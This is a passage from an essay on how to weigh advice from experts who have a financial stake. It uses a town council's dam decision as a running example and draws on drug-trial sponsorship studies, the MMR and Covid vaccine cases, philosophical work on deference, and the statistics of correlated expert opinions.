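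The firm's stake makes it likely that the firm searched hard for evidence and would have shown the council anything it found. The failed search, rather than the stake itself, counts against the claim, since a strong case from the same firm would have made the council more confident in it.

A weak case is much weaker evidence after a brief search. If the engineer spent only one afternoon at the dam, her chance of producing a strong case might be 0.35 if the dam is unsafe and 0.30 if it is safe. If she then failed to produce one, the credence that the dam is unsafe would fall only from 0.20 to 0.19.

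Woods gives a similar argument about a fanatical spokesman for a policy that people have debated for years. If there were a sound case for the policy, he of all people should have found it by now, so his failure to produce one is some reason to doubt the policy. Woods adds that the argument assumes that the question has a definite answer and that the truth will eventually come out. The first assumption is safe for a dam, but the second may not be, because concrete can take decades to show damage.

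A single report can also leave out evidence that readers would expect to see. Hahn and colleagues discuss a reference letter in which the writer says only that a university applicant is punctual and polite. Both are good qualities, but a reader who expects the writer to know the applicant's academic ability will think less of the applicant because the letter doesn't mention it. If an experienced dam engineer wrote forty pages calling for a new dam and gave no strength tests for the wall, the council could reasonably suspect that the tests had not helped her case. The same omission would mean very little in a road surveyor's report.

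### Doctors, sponsors and stated rigour

In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested whether doctors discount a study because of its sponsor even when they can see how carefully it was done. They approached 503 American specialists in internal medicine, and 269 took part, according to a summary by the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* describes the study's design. Each doctor read three short summaries of invented trials of made-up drugs for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. The trials had low, medium or high rigour, based on features such as randomisation, blinding, size and length of follow-up. Each summary named either a large drug company or the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) as the funder, or didn't mention funding. The doctors said how rigorous they thought each trial was, how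 confident they were in its results, and how willing they would be to prescribe the drug.

The doctors recognised good methods and preferred drugs from the more rigorous trials. At equal rigour, they gave NIH trials the most credit, trials with no stated funding less, and industry trials the least. *NEJM: Overly Defensive, or Just Naive?* (Howard Brody, 2012) reports that they were about half as willing to prescribe a drug after an industry trial as after an NIH trial. This figure is a ratio of odds, so if 60 per cent of doctors would prescribe a drug after an NIH trial, about 43 per cent would do so after an industry trial.

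Kesselheim says in Medical Xpress' *Can disclosure hurt the translation of research?* (2012) that doctors marked down industry research "similarly for high-quality studies and low-quality studies". Darrow (2012) reports in *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?* that this worried the researchers, who thought that rigour, not funding, should be a primary determinant of a trial's credibility.

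The journal's editor-in-chief, Jeffrey Drazen, agreed with them in an editorial called "Believe the Data". He argued that doctors should judge a trial by its design, the quality of its data and the fairness of its reporting. He added that patients had taken risks to provide the data, and that doctors owed them the courtesy of believing it.

A reader cannot see whether a trial was reported fairly. Brody mentions a seven-page article whose flaws a reader might find only by working through 8,500 pages of data. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) makes the same objection. Even when a trial is large, randomised and blinded, the company may have left its negative trials unpublished, swapped the main outcome for a more flattering one, or compared its drug with a weak competitor. The summary of a trial is only part of the argument for a drug, so a reader who has the summary still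 has reason to consider who sponsored the trial. The patients' courage deserves respect, but it doesn't tell us whether the company published all of their results.

The doctors were therefore right to keep some discount for rigorous trials. Whether it should have been as large as the discount for poor trials depends on what they feared. Suppose a company runs four trials of a drug and publishes the best. If chance typically moves each result by about 4 points (the standard error), the published figure will be about 4 points too high on average. If each trial were sixteen times as large, the standard error would be 1 point and the exaggeration about 1 point. Large trials thus give some protection against selective publication, but none against the use of a weak competitor, which exaggerates the drug's benefit as much in a large trial as in a small one.

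Worst Pills, Best Pills' *A Healthy Dose of Skepticism Is Well Justified* (2012) also made the point about unpublished trials, but it accused Drazen of defending the journal's advertising revenue, which is a circumstantial ad hominem. The accusation may be a good reason to read his editorial carefully, but anyone can find the gap in his argument without knowing who advertises in the journal. The same kind of attack could be made against the study he was discussing, since The Incidental Economist notes that three of the study's nine authors reported payments from drug companies or their trade association.

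The experiment cannot show whether the doctors' discount was the right size, because the drugs were imaginary and had no true effects to compare with the doctors' judgements. The Incidental Economist adds that examples of misconduct by drug companies do not show how much more common bias is in their research. Oostrom's later work, which gives a better idea, found a sponsorship effect close to zero among registered trials. A doctor might therefore do better to check whether a trial was registered than to discount every company's trials equally.

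Doctors may also discount industry trials less in practice than they did in this study. The participants knew that the trials were invented and that the research was about funding disclosures, which probably drew their attention to the funder. Two other randomised studies found no clear discount. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, disclosing industry funding did not change how credible Dutch psychiatrists found a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic. Psychiatrists who saw drug company representatives or received company funding found the trial more credible, so their own ties may have affected their judgment.

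The other study, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave general practitioners summaries of real trials. Disclosure had no statistically significant effect on their confidence in the conclusions. They rated the treatment's benefit 0.8 points lower when the summary included both the funding and the authors' conflicts of interest (confidence interval from 1.7 points lower to 0.02 higher), so disclosure may have led them to discount the benefit modestly.

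### Two claims about vaccines

In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and twelve colleagues published a paper in the *Lancet* about twelve children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, most of them autistic. Parents or doctors had linked the start of eight children's behavioural problems to the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Wakefield and his colleagues wrote that they had not proved a connection, but he publicly called for separate vaccines, and vaccination rates in Britain fell.

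Wakefield had not told readers that he was working for lawyers who were preparing a case against the vaccine's manufacturers. The journalist Brian Deer revealed the arrangement in 2004 and later reported that Wakefield had been paid more than £400,000. Campaigners against the vaccine had also helped to find some of the children, so it was to be expected that many of the families would tell similar stories.

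Strong evidence against the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism already existed by 2004. In 2002 Kreesten Madsen and colleagues published a study of all 537,303 children born in Denmark from 1991 to 1998. Children who had received the vaccine had 0.92 times the risk of autism of those who had not, with a confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.24. This made a large increase in risk very unlikely but did not rule out a small one. In 2019 a second Danish study, of 657,461 children, narrowed the interval to 0.85 to 1.02.

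The payments gave readers reason to distrust Wakefield's twelve cases, while the Danish figures contradicted his claim. If Deer had discovered the payments in 1998, readers would have had good reason to set the paper aside, but they would have learned nothing new about the vaccine. Anyone who rejected the claim in 2003 because of the Danish study had a sound reason to do so, even without knowing about the payments.

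Pfizer had a far larger stake in its Covid-19 vaccine, and that stake was public. The company ran the main trial, which it sponsored with its partner BioNTech, and analysed the data. In December 2020 it reported 8 cases of Covid-19 among people who received the vaccine and 162 in a placebo group of about the same size, an efficacy of 95 per cent. It earned about $37 billion from the vaccine in 2021. The councillor's reasoning implies that the vaccine should not have worked, because Pfizer stood to profit from it.

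Israel vaccinated its population early, which let researchers outside Pfizer check how well the company's vaccine worked. In February 2021 Noa Dagan and colleagues compared 596,618 vaccinated members of Clalit, the country's largest health organisation, with the same number of similar unvaccinated people. From a week after the second dose, the vaccinated group had 94 per cent fewer cases with symptoms (confidence interval 87 to 98 per cent). The study was not a randomised trial, so vaccinated people might have had fewer cases partly because they were more careful. But the two groups had similar infection rates in the first days after the first dose, before the vaccine could have had much effect, which makes that explanation less likely. A national study by Israel's health ministry also found high protection, but Pfizer employees co-wrote it, so it was a weaker check on the company.

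These two cases show that people with a large stake in a claim can be right or wrong. In both, data from large populations did far more to settle the matter than anything about the claimants' finances. Because both cases are famous for how they turned out, they cannot show how often people with a stake are right.

The Israeli data confirmed what Pfizer had said about two doses over a few months, but not everything Pfizer might recommend. In July 2021 the company announced that it would ask American regulators to authorise a third dose, which would also increase its sales. The regulators and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention replied the same day that fully vaccinated Americans did not need one at that time. That autumn, Israeli researchers reported that people aged 60 or over who had received a third dose had much lower rates of severe illness than those who had received two.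 This finding gave Pfizer's recommendation for older people support that the success of the first two doses could not have provided.

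## When to defer to an expert who has a stake

Israel studied a vaccine by comparing hundreds of thousands of cases, but a town can't study its own dam that way. The council has one engineer's report. It could defer to her, replacing its own judgement with hers, or treat her opinion as one piece of evidence among others. Philosophers disagree about which is right even when the expert has nothing to gain.

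### Replacing one's own judgement or weighing advice

Joseph Raz argued that a political authority gives people reasons that replace their own, and Linda Zagzebski applied his idea to belief. She thinks laypeople should treat an expert's judgement the way a driver who accepts the law's authority treats a red light. The driver still has other reasons, such as being late or the price of a ticket, but stops without weighing them, which is called preemption. Lackey describes their position and argues against it in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*.

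The main argument for preemption concerns track records. Of 100 dams like the town's, 20 are unsafe. A council that assumed they were all safe would judge 80 correctly, and an engineer with no stake would judge 90 correctly. The council would match her 90 if it always adopted her verdict, but it would get only 85 right if it stuck to its own view in half of the cases where they disagreed. Raz concludes that people can match the authority's record only if they let its judgement replace theirs completely.

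Zagzebski also cites experiments in which rats and people guessed whether a light would flash green or red. When the light was green 75 per cent of the time, rats always chose green and were right 75 per cent of the time. People chose green on about 75 per cent of their guesses, which would make them right only about 63 per cent of the time.

But an expert may say something outrageous. Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. She says the patient is surer that this is wrong than that the doctor is an authority, so the doctor stops being one. Lackey objects that the patient can conclude this only by comparing the order with what they already know about pills, and preemption forbids such comparisons. Some people will also go on trusting the expert. If a churchgoer still regards a pastor as an authority after he says that women are morally inferior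 to men, preemption makes it rational to believe him.

Lackey also denies that the track-record argument supports preemption. A council that always gave the engineer's opinion more weight than all the other evidence would have the same record as one that deferred. A council that made a few well-chosen exceptions would do better. If the engineer condemned three sound dams because she had plainly mixed up their files, and the council overruled her only on those three, it would judge 93 dams correctly.

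Lackey views an expert as an adviser whose opinion people should weigh with everything else they know. Jurors do this when they hear experts from both sides. A novice may have nothing to weigh an opinion against, as when a forensic scientist explains gunshot residue to someone who has never heard of it. Lackey answers that the novice may still have evidence about how reliable the scientist is, and that this evidence may justify accepting whatever the scientist says.

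Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, defends preemption with a different argument. He argues that an expert has more evidence than a layperson and reasons better from it, so a layperson who brings in their own reasons will only move away from the better answer. This is partly right. Suppose an engineer with no stake takes into account the record of similar dams and puts the chance that this one is unsafe at 0.69. The council's starting figure of 0.2 came from the same record. The council should simply adopt 0.69, because combining the two figures as though they were separate evidence would count the record twice and give 0.36.

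The argument fails when the layperson knows something the expert does not. If the dam keeper cleared a blocked drain last month and nobody told the engineer, the council should allow for that. The advice view covers both cases, since under it the council can give its own reasons no extra weight when the expert has already used them.

### What a stake changes

A defender of preemption has to say whether an expert with a stake is still an authority. Grundmann says that laypeople who find signs of bias or vested interests in an expert should not follow that expert's lead, even if the expertise is real. Zagzebski's less strict test is whether the layperson is more likely to reach the truth by adopting the expert's belief than by working alone.

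The engineer can easily fail that test. If there is a 50% chance that she would say "replace" whatever the dam's condition, she is right about only 55 dams in 100, while the council would be right about 80 by assuming that every dam was safe. She does worse than that assumption once the chance exceeds about one in seven.

Yet her advice is still worth having. If she says "replace", the council's credence rises from 0.20 to 0.30, which is enough to justify a new dam if a failure would cost £45 million. If she says "leave it", her advice is as informative as the same advice from an independent engineer. A stake can therefore be large enough to cancel her authority without making her report useless. Grundmann's account is compatible with this, because he thinks an expert's statement both gives the layperson a reason to believe the claim and undercuts the layperson's own reasons. A stake can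 remove the second effect and only weaken the first.

Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, calls situations like the council's "strategic expertise contexts". One side knows far more than the other, both sides know this, and their interests differ enough to give the listener some reason for doubt. Examples include a mechanic recommending a repair and a doctor explaining why an operation went badly. Guerrero argues that in these situations a listener who does nothing to check a claim is not justified in believing it. Even if the claim is true, the listener doesn't know it, because a similar expert could easily have misled them.

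That is a good reason for the council not to say it knows the dam is unsafe, but not to ignore the report, because the council can sensibly spend money on a risk of 0.30 without knowing whether the dam will fail. Guerrero thinks people should discount a paid opinion entirely only in the extreme case where the expert gives it solely for the money and the client would want people to believe it whether or not it was true.

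A stake also makes it harder to recognise a good adviser. Lackey suggests that novices who cannot tell which expert is right can still tell which one explains things clearly, listens well and keeps an open mind. Those qualities are useful, but good salespeople have them too, so a novice could mistake a sales pitch for good advice.

### Choosing between experts who disagree

The shareholder says the dam should be replaced, and the engineer working for the taxpayers' group says it is safe. Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem, in which a layperson has to decide which of two experts to trust without becoming an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the two experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other expert assessments of the two, their interests and biases, and their track records.

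Much of an expert's argument is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether it is true. The novice may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman takes this as some evidence of greater expertise, though he warns that well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. Guerrero thinks coaching nearly destroys the value of this evidence, because a coach can train a witness to reply confidently to every objection, even when the witness has no answer to it.

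Interests are easier to compare. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports funded by non-profit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. If only one of two experts has a stake, and the novice has no other reason to prefer either, Goldman thinks the novice should trust the expert without a stake more. But both of the council's engineers have stakes. A whole field may also share a bias, for instance by exaggerating its findings to attract funding, and outsiders would find that very hard to detect.

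When all the well-informed people have something to gain, Goldman's five sources are not equally damaged:

| Source of evidence | What it can still show |
|---|---|
| Arguments | Whether a claim survives questions from someone who would profit if it were false |
| Agreement of other experts | Something if their stakes differ, very little if they would all profit from the same answer |
| Credentials | That an expert has the training, but not that they are being candid |
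| Interests | Which way each expert probably leans, and who has less to gain |
| Track record | A good deal where anyone can see the outcome, but little about false alarms |

Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence if they copied one another, and it is strongest when an expert agrees against their own interest. If an engineer whose company repairs old dams says that repairing this one would waste money, that gives the council much better support for the shareholder's case against repair than three more builders would.

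Guerrero adds that a record of honesty matters as well as a record of success. Many of the warning signs he lists take little technical knowledge to understand, such as refusing to release data, quoting people out of context, repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutation, or giving paid testimony that conflicts with what the expert has said elsewhere. Such a record is hard to find, though, because nobody has compiled one for most local engineers.

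Another possibility is to change the expert's incentives. Guerrero recalls that the officials responsible for protecting China Southern Airlines' computers from the millennium bug were in the air as the year 2000 began. Similarly, the council could test an engineer's claim that a dam is sound by asking her to live below it. This would not deter her from falsely warning that the dam is unsafe, because someone living below a dam has good reason to want a new one.

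### Disputes that a novice cannot settle

Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that novices cannot use tests like Goldman's to settle the disputes in which they most need help, because applying the tests properly takes expertise they lack. To decide whether a consensus is trustworthy, for example, they would need to know how much scientists in that field should rely on one another's work, which varies between and even within fields.

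Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when experts judge questions outside their own field, as when a virologist assesses the economics of lockdowns. If trained experts are unreliable outside their field, Levy sees no reason to expect novices to do better.

Levy's main example is climate change. Those who deny that people are causing it can point to scientists with excellent credentials, including Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. They accuse mainstream scientists of having a financial interest too, because research grants pay many of their salaries. Levy does not think the two sides' incentives are equally corrupting, but he thinks a novice who is really unsure could not tell. People on both sides already check credentials and funding through institutions they trust, so the checks extend whatever trust they started with, whether or not it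 was well placed.

Grundmann is more hopeful. He thinks laypeople should start by trusting the scientific community, follow its consensus, and withdraw their trust if they learn it has broken its own standards. Levy would probably reply that this works only for people who already trust the right institutions. Levy would rather change the environment in which people choose, so that reliable sources reach more people and are easier to recognise. He compares this to the trade associations and government rules that developed when buyers no longer knew sellers personally.

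Levy's argument is strong for long-running public disputes, but weaker for the dam. He observes that people would usually have already used any simple check that could settle a dispute, so the disputes that last are those that simple checks cannot settle. The dispute about the dam is new, and perhaps nobody has yet asked for the test log or remeasured the wall. Nobody has spent years building sham institutes to confuse the town, either. Levy accepts that a reminder to check for a financial interest can sometimes help.

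The council can also decide what to do without working out which engineer is right. If a failure would cost £100 million, for example, the engineers' dispute would matter only if one of them could lower the council's estimate of the probability of failure below 0.1.

### Experts who care about the answer

In a later paper, Guerrero moves on from experts whose incentives differ from the listener's and discusses "interested experts," whose knowledge comes with distinctive values. One of his examples is a lung specialist who has treated cancer patients for decades and now campaigns for stricter cigarette regulation. Sometimes the knowledge produces the values, sometimes people learn about a subject because they already care about it, and sometimes one experience, such as surviving an assault, produces both.

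Guerrero asks whether people with a stake should serve on juries. American lawyers can have a potential juror removed for a stated reason, such as a family tie to one of the parties, and can remove a limited number without giving a reason. Guerrero would remove only people with narrow interests, meaning their own wealth or health or that of their family and close friends. He would keep people with broad interests, who want what they think is better for others.

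Guerrero argues that nobody comes to a case without a background. In 1974 Leon Higginbotham, a Black judge, refused to withdraw from a race discrimination case. He pointed out that Black lawyers had argued almost exclusively before white judges without asking them to withdraw from such cases. Guerrero also thinks ignorance can distort a verdict as much as involvement can. A juror who doesn't know how sailors talk may believe one sailor's lurid threat to stab another, when people on the waterfront would know it was bluster.

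Guerrero further argues that a campaigner against sexual assault wants the guilty convicted, and so has no reason to be careless about who is guilty. This is less convincing, because someone can sincerely want the right verdict and still judge too quickly, as the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment did when they tried to value a company impartially. Guerrero admits that only evidence could show how much broad interests affect jurors. A juror also claims expertise in a private room, where no lawyer can question the claim.

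Under Guerrero's distinction, an engineer who campaigns for safer dams because one burst above her home town has a broad interest, and the shareholder has a narrow one. But unlike a juror, who decides a case, the shareholder only advises, so the council can use what she knows and still keep her out of the decision.

### Dividing the question

The council can rely on the engineer for facts that somebody can check, but decide for itself how to weigh the costs and who should do the work.

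The council can check the engineer's results without repeating the whole inspection. Suppose she reports results for twelve cores, three of them falsified. If the council picks four of the twelve cores at random and sends them to another laboratory, it has about a 75 per cent chance of retesting at least one with a falsified result. An engineer who expects this check has good reason to report her measurements accurately.

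The engineer can estimate how many houses a flood would reach, but the council should decide whether lowering that risk is worth giving up a new school, because she has no special knowledge of how much risk the residents ought to accept.

Keeping control of the contract may help even more, because it can change her incentives. If the council announces before she inspects the dam that her firm cannot win the work, her shares no longer give her a reason to say "replace". Suppose a failure would cost £25 million, and the next cheapest builder charges £11 million instead of £10 million. If there were a 0.5 chance that the engineer would say "replace" regardless, the council would keep the dam whatever she said, at an expected cost of £5 million. If barring her firm makes her as reliable as an engineer with no stake, the council can follow her advice, and the expected cost falls to about £3.4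 million even at the higher price. The rule would fail if her firm could profit in another way, such as by supplying the concrete.

But divided deference does not cover questions that are neither readily checkable nor about the town's values, such as how likely the dam is to fail within ten years. Levy similarly notes that a driver can tell that new brake pads work, but that this does not show the old ones needed replacing.

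The council needs an expert to estimate the dam's chance of failing, and this is the estimate that the engineer's stake is most likely to distort. If her firm can still win the contract, the council has to discount her estimate or find somebody else to make one. If she is honest, however, discounting her estimate can lead the council to keep unsafe dams. Most of the dams that an honest engineer condemns are unsafe, and a council that guessed 0.5 for her bias and put the cost of a failure at £25 million would keep them all.

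### How true facts can steer a decision

A more serious objection to dividing the question is that the engineer may influence the council's part of the decision by choosing which facts to supply, even if all of them are true.

Wording alone can make the same risk sound much more alarming. If the risk is the same every year, a dam with a 30 per cent chance of failing within ten years has a 96.5 per cent chance of not failing in any one year.

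Which options the expert presents can matter more. Suppose the council puts the probability that the dam is unsafe at 0.30, and a failure would cost £45 million. The engineer compares leaving the dam alone with replacing it, but does not mention that the town could reinforce the wall for £2 million and remove three-quarters of the risk.

| Option | Cost of work | Expected cost of failure | Total |
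|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the dam alone | £0 | £13.5 million | £13.5 million |
| Replace it | £10 million | £0 | £10 million |
| Reinforce the wall | £2 million | £3.4 million | £5.4 million |

If the council sees only the first two rows, it will choose replacement and spend nearly twice as much as it needs to, even though every figure it uses would pass a check and it weighs the costs on its own.

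The council can make this harder by deciding what the report must cover before the engineer starts work. It could require her to state every risk both per year and over ten years, and to price each option on a list the council supplies. An engineer in another region, with no prospect of a contract, could draw up that list without visiting the dam, because it takes only general knowledge of how towns deal with old embankments. The list might still miss a remedy that only someone who had inspected this dam would think of. The council could reduce that risk by sending the finished report to the repair company, which would profit from pointing out any repair the shareholder had left out.

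## What makes a second opinion independent

The council could also ask a second engineer to inspect the dam. That engineer can be independent in two senses, having no stake in the decision and not sharing the first adviser's errors, and may be independent in only one of them. A retired professor who, unlike the first adviser, owns no shares has no stake. But if he is convinced by her report and it left out eight dry cores, he will be wrong about the dam for the same reason she is. A builder who drills his own cores may hope to win the contract, but her choice of cores can't mislead him.

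After the shareholder said "replace", the council's credence that the dam is unsafe was 0.30, based on a guess that there was a 0.5 chance she would say so whatever the dam's condition. The table shows how that credence changes after a report from a second engineer, who is right nine times in ten when no stake sways him.

| Second engineer | If he says "replace" | If he says "leave it" |
|---|---|---|
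| No stake, own evidence | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| No stake, repeats whatever the shareholder said | 0.30 | Cannot happen |
| Same shares, own evidence, and the shares sway the two engineers on different dams | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Same shares, own evidence, and the shares sway both engineers or neither | 0.31 | 0.20 |

In the bottom row, the probability that both engineers say "replace" is 0.905 if the dam is unsafe and 0.505 if it is safe. The ratio for the two reports together is 1.79, hardly more than the 1.73 for the shareholder's report alone. If the engineers disagreed, the council would learn that the shares had swayed neither of them, but their honest verdicts would cancel out and leave the credence at its original 0.20.

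Two advisers can make the same mistakes because they share a financial stake, or for reasons that have nothing to do with money.

### When agreement adds nothing

Goldman argues that a second expert's agreement may add no evidence even if that expert is as accurate as the first. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is right as often as the guru, but someone who has already asked the guru learns nothing more by asking the followers.

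To see why, write X for the shareholder saying "replace" and Y for the second engineer saying it. By the rules of probability, the likelihood ratio for both reports together is a product:

P(X and Y | unsafe) / P(X and Y | safe) = [P(X | unsafe) / P(X | safe)] × [P(Y | X, unsafe) / P(Y | X, safe)]

The first bracket is the ratio for the shareholder's report alone, so anything the second engineer adds must be in the second bracket. That bracket is how often he agrees with her when she is right to condemn a dam, divided by how often he agrees when she is wrong. A blind follower always agrees, so the bracket is 1/1 and the council's credence stays at 0.30. It also stays at 0.30 if he agrees with 80 per cent of her correct warnings and 80 per cent of her false alarms, because 0.8/0.8 is also 1. Goldman calls someone like this a "non-discriminating reflector".

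A second engineer's agreement about a dam's condition counts only if he is more likely to agree when the first engineer is right than when she is wrong. It counts in full if the two opinions are conditionally independent, meaning that someone who already knew the dam's true condition could not use one engineer's verdict to help predict the other's. Goldman points out that partial independence is enough to add something. The second engineer might reach his view separately, for example by taking his own core samples, or he might start from her report and look for objections she had not considered.

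Two experts can agree often without copying each other. If two engineers judging whether dams are safe are each right nine times in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 82 dams in 100 because both are usually right. A council that consults them should worry if their mistakes are usually about the same dams.

Goldman rejected a suggestion by the philosopher John Pollock that would have the council assume two engineers are conditionally independent unless it has evidence that they aren't. People who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person, and an outsider has good reason to suspect this. The number of experts on each side can therefore mislead. If the shareholder had no stake and said "replace", and nine other engineers simply followed her, two engineers who had inspected the dam separately and said "leave it" would outweigh all ten.

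### Followers who choose well

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his proof of it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection with an example. Suppose several sensible people believe tomorrow will be cold only because one forecaster said so. They may be good at judging forecasters even if they are bad at forecasting, so their trust in this one is a reason to trust the forecast more. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's later book, finds this persuasive and applies it to climate science. Even if most climate scientists rely on a few colleagues for a particular result, they are well placed to know which colleagues deserve that trust.

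In the dam example, suppose the shareholder's former business partner has no evidence about the dam but knows whether money sways her, and endorses her report only if it doesn't. His endorsement would raise the council's credence from 0.30 to 0.69, the same as if an engineer with no stake had written the report.

Coady is right that someone who merely repeats an expert's verdict can add support to it, so we can't conclude that the partner's opinion adds nothing just because he copied it. But the example does not refute Goldman's algebra. From the council's point of view, the partner is more likely to endorse a correct "replace" than a mistaken one, because the mistaken ones come mostly from engineers who are swayed by money. The second bracket is therefore greater than 1, and the partner isn't a non-discriminating reflector.

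The gain from endorsements is also limited. Once the council is sure that the engineer who owns shares is honest and competent, further endorsements from people who have not examined the dam add nothing. Most people who vouch for an engineer also know more about her skill than about how her shares affect her judgement.

Barnett's *Belief Dependence* discusses a related argument by Lackey, who thinks that an opinion can rest entirely on someone else's and still count, provided that its holder checked the source critically. Barnett accepts much of this, but he describes a case in which the opinions of careful, rational people add nothing to one another. Millions of people tell a chicken's sex from its strut, while Dawn tells it from the movement of its head. Each method is right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say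 it is male, an onlooker should think the two answers equally likely, because one of the methods has failed on this chicken and the number of people using each doesn't show which.

Barnett concludes that when an outsider could have predicted with certainty that a group of people would agree, their shared opinion is worth only as much as one member's. The council can apply a similar test before it pays for a second opinion by asking whether this engineer would be likely to notice if the shareholder were wrong about this dam.

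### How many experts a group is worth

Most experts' errors are partly correlated. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that when experts estimate a number and their errors are correlated, the group provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent experts, often surprisingly few.

The simplest case has *n* equally accurate experts, where the errors of any two have the same correlation *r*. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical. If each expert's error has variance *v*, the variance of their average is:

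*v* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The average of *k* independent experts would have variance *v*/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Experts consulted | Worth if *r* = 0.1 | Worth if *r* = 0.5 | Worth if *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.25 |

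As the group grows, *k* approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.5, five experts are worth 1.7 independent ones and a thousand are worth slightly less than two, so the council would do better to find two engineers whose errors are unrelated.

The earlier seepage measurements show how large *r* can be. The shareholder's measurement error had a variance of 25, and the council's uncertainty about how much she exaggerates had a variance of 100. If five engineers own the same shares and all exaggerate by the same unknown amount, they have 100 of their total variance of 125 in common, so *r* is 0.8. Together they provide about as much information as 1.2 independent engineers with the same total variance. Averaging their figures removes most of the measurement error but does not reduce the exaggeration.

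Opposite leanings can have the reverse effect. If two engineers' errors have a correlation of −0.5, because whatever makes one estimate too high tends to make the other too low, the formula gives 4, so the pair is worth more than two engineers whose errors are unrelated. This is a statistical argument for consulting advisers with opposed stakes, but it assumes that they don't change their reports in response to each other.

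In practice, nobody will know *r* for a pair of dam engineers. Experts also differ in accuracy, and some pairs are more alike than others. Jacobs (1995) notes in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* that the equivalent number can sometimes be calculated exactly and sometimes only bounded. The formula is most useful as a warning against counting each expert as a full independent opinion.

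### Where shared errors come from

The council can't measure the correlation, but it can look for its causes. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives the example of a patient who hears the same diagnosis from two doctors. The doctors may have used the same test results, trained in similar ways, or talked to each other. Any of these could explain their agreement, but each has different consequences.

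Shared data is probably the easiest source of dependence to overlook. According to Pilditch and colleagues, experiments show that people underestimate how much two opinions overlap when they rest on the same evidence, though they seem better at allowing for similar backgrounds. A second reading of the same evidence can still catch errors of judgement. The Swiss dentists all saw the same X-ray, and only a minority recommended a filling.

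Similar training makes engineers use similar methods. If every engineer in the region learned a rule of thumb that overstates cracking in old concrete, they will all condemn the same sound dams. Wright, in *Value of independence between experts*, distinguishes two senses of independence, making up one's own mind and having a different perspective. He values both because they allow a wider range of criticism and so make a mistaken consensus less likely. Two engineers from the same school who never speak to each other are independent only in the first sense.

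A common funder can bias experts in the same direction even if it pays them a flat fee. In Murrie and Boccaccini's experiment, for example, two experts on the prosecution's side would tend to err the same way. Referral can also make a second opinion less independent. If the shareholder recommends the second engineer, she may choose someone who thinks like her, and he may hope she will recommend him again.

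Knowing the first opinion can make a second expert's agreement less informative and his disagreement more informative. Suppose the second engineer reads the shareholder's report first and is reluctant to contradict her. He agrees with 99 per cent of her correct warnings and 80 per cent of her false alarms. If he agrees this time, the council's credence in her warning rises only from 0.30 to 0.35. If he disagrees, it drops to 0.02, lower than the 0.05 that follows disagreement from an engineer who never saw her report. He would hardly ever overrule a correct warning, so when he disagrees, he has probably found a real mistake.

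Pilditch and colleagues point out that dependence can sometimes be an advantage in this way, and that people fail to appreciate it. They give another example from the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. Two different instruments usually provide better evidence than one instrument used twice. But if nobody knows whether an instrument works, repeating the measurement can be more useful, because a broken instrument that produces random readings is unlikely to give the same one twice. A council that doubts a new gauge might sensibly begin by taking a second reading from it.

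### How a second opinion changes the first

So far, we have assumed that the shareholder gives the same advice whether or not anyone checks it. *Conflicted advice and second opinions* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2015) reports four online experiments on whether advisers with a conflict of interest behave differently when they know a second opinion is available.

In each experiment, an advisee saw only nine of the 900 dots on a grid and estimated how many of the 900 were filled in. The first adviser saw the whole grid and, in the first three experiments, knew that the answer was 301. An advisee who came within 10 dots earned a $5 voucher. The adviser earned $5 if the advisee's estimate was up to 99 dots too high and $10 if it was 100 or more too high. A second adviser, when there was one, earned money only if the advisee was accurate. Advisees knew how their advisers were paid.

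| Experiment and condition | First adviser's average exaggeration (dots) | Advisees who were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| **1.** No second adviser | 120 | 29% |
| Second adviser, first adviser unaware | 92 | 47% |
| Second adviser, first adviser aware | 173 | 49% |
| **2.** No second adviser | 112 | 22% |
| Second opinion available for $2 | 173 | 40% |
| Free second opinion | 183 | 44% |
| **3.** Expert second opinion for 50 cents | 70 | 80% |
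| Expert second opinion for $3 | 115 | 46% |
| Poor second opinion for 50 cents | 142 | 16% |
| Poor second opinion for $3 | 157 | 9% |
| **4.** One round, no second adviser | 46 | 23% |
| One round, second adviser | 70 | 47% |
| Possible further rounds, no second adviser | 37 | 21% |
| Possible further rounds, second adviser | 31 | 36% |

The first experiment had 146 pairs of first advisers and advisees. Of the advisers who knew about a second opinion, 79 per cent exaggerated by at least 10 dots, compared with 51 per cent of the others. In the second experiment, with 268 pairs, advisers exaggerated about as much when the advisee could buy a second opinion as when the advisee was certain to get one.

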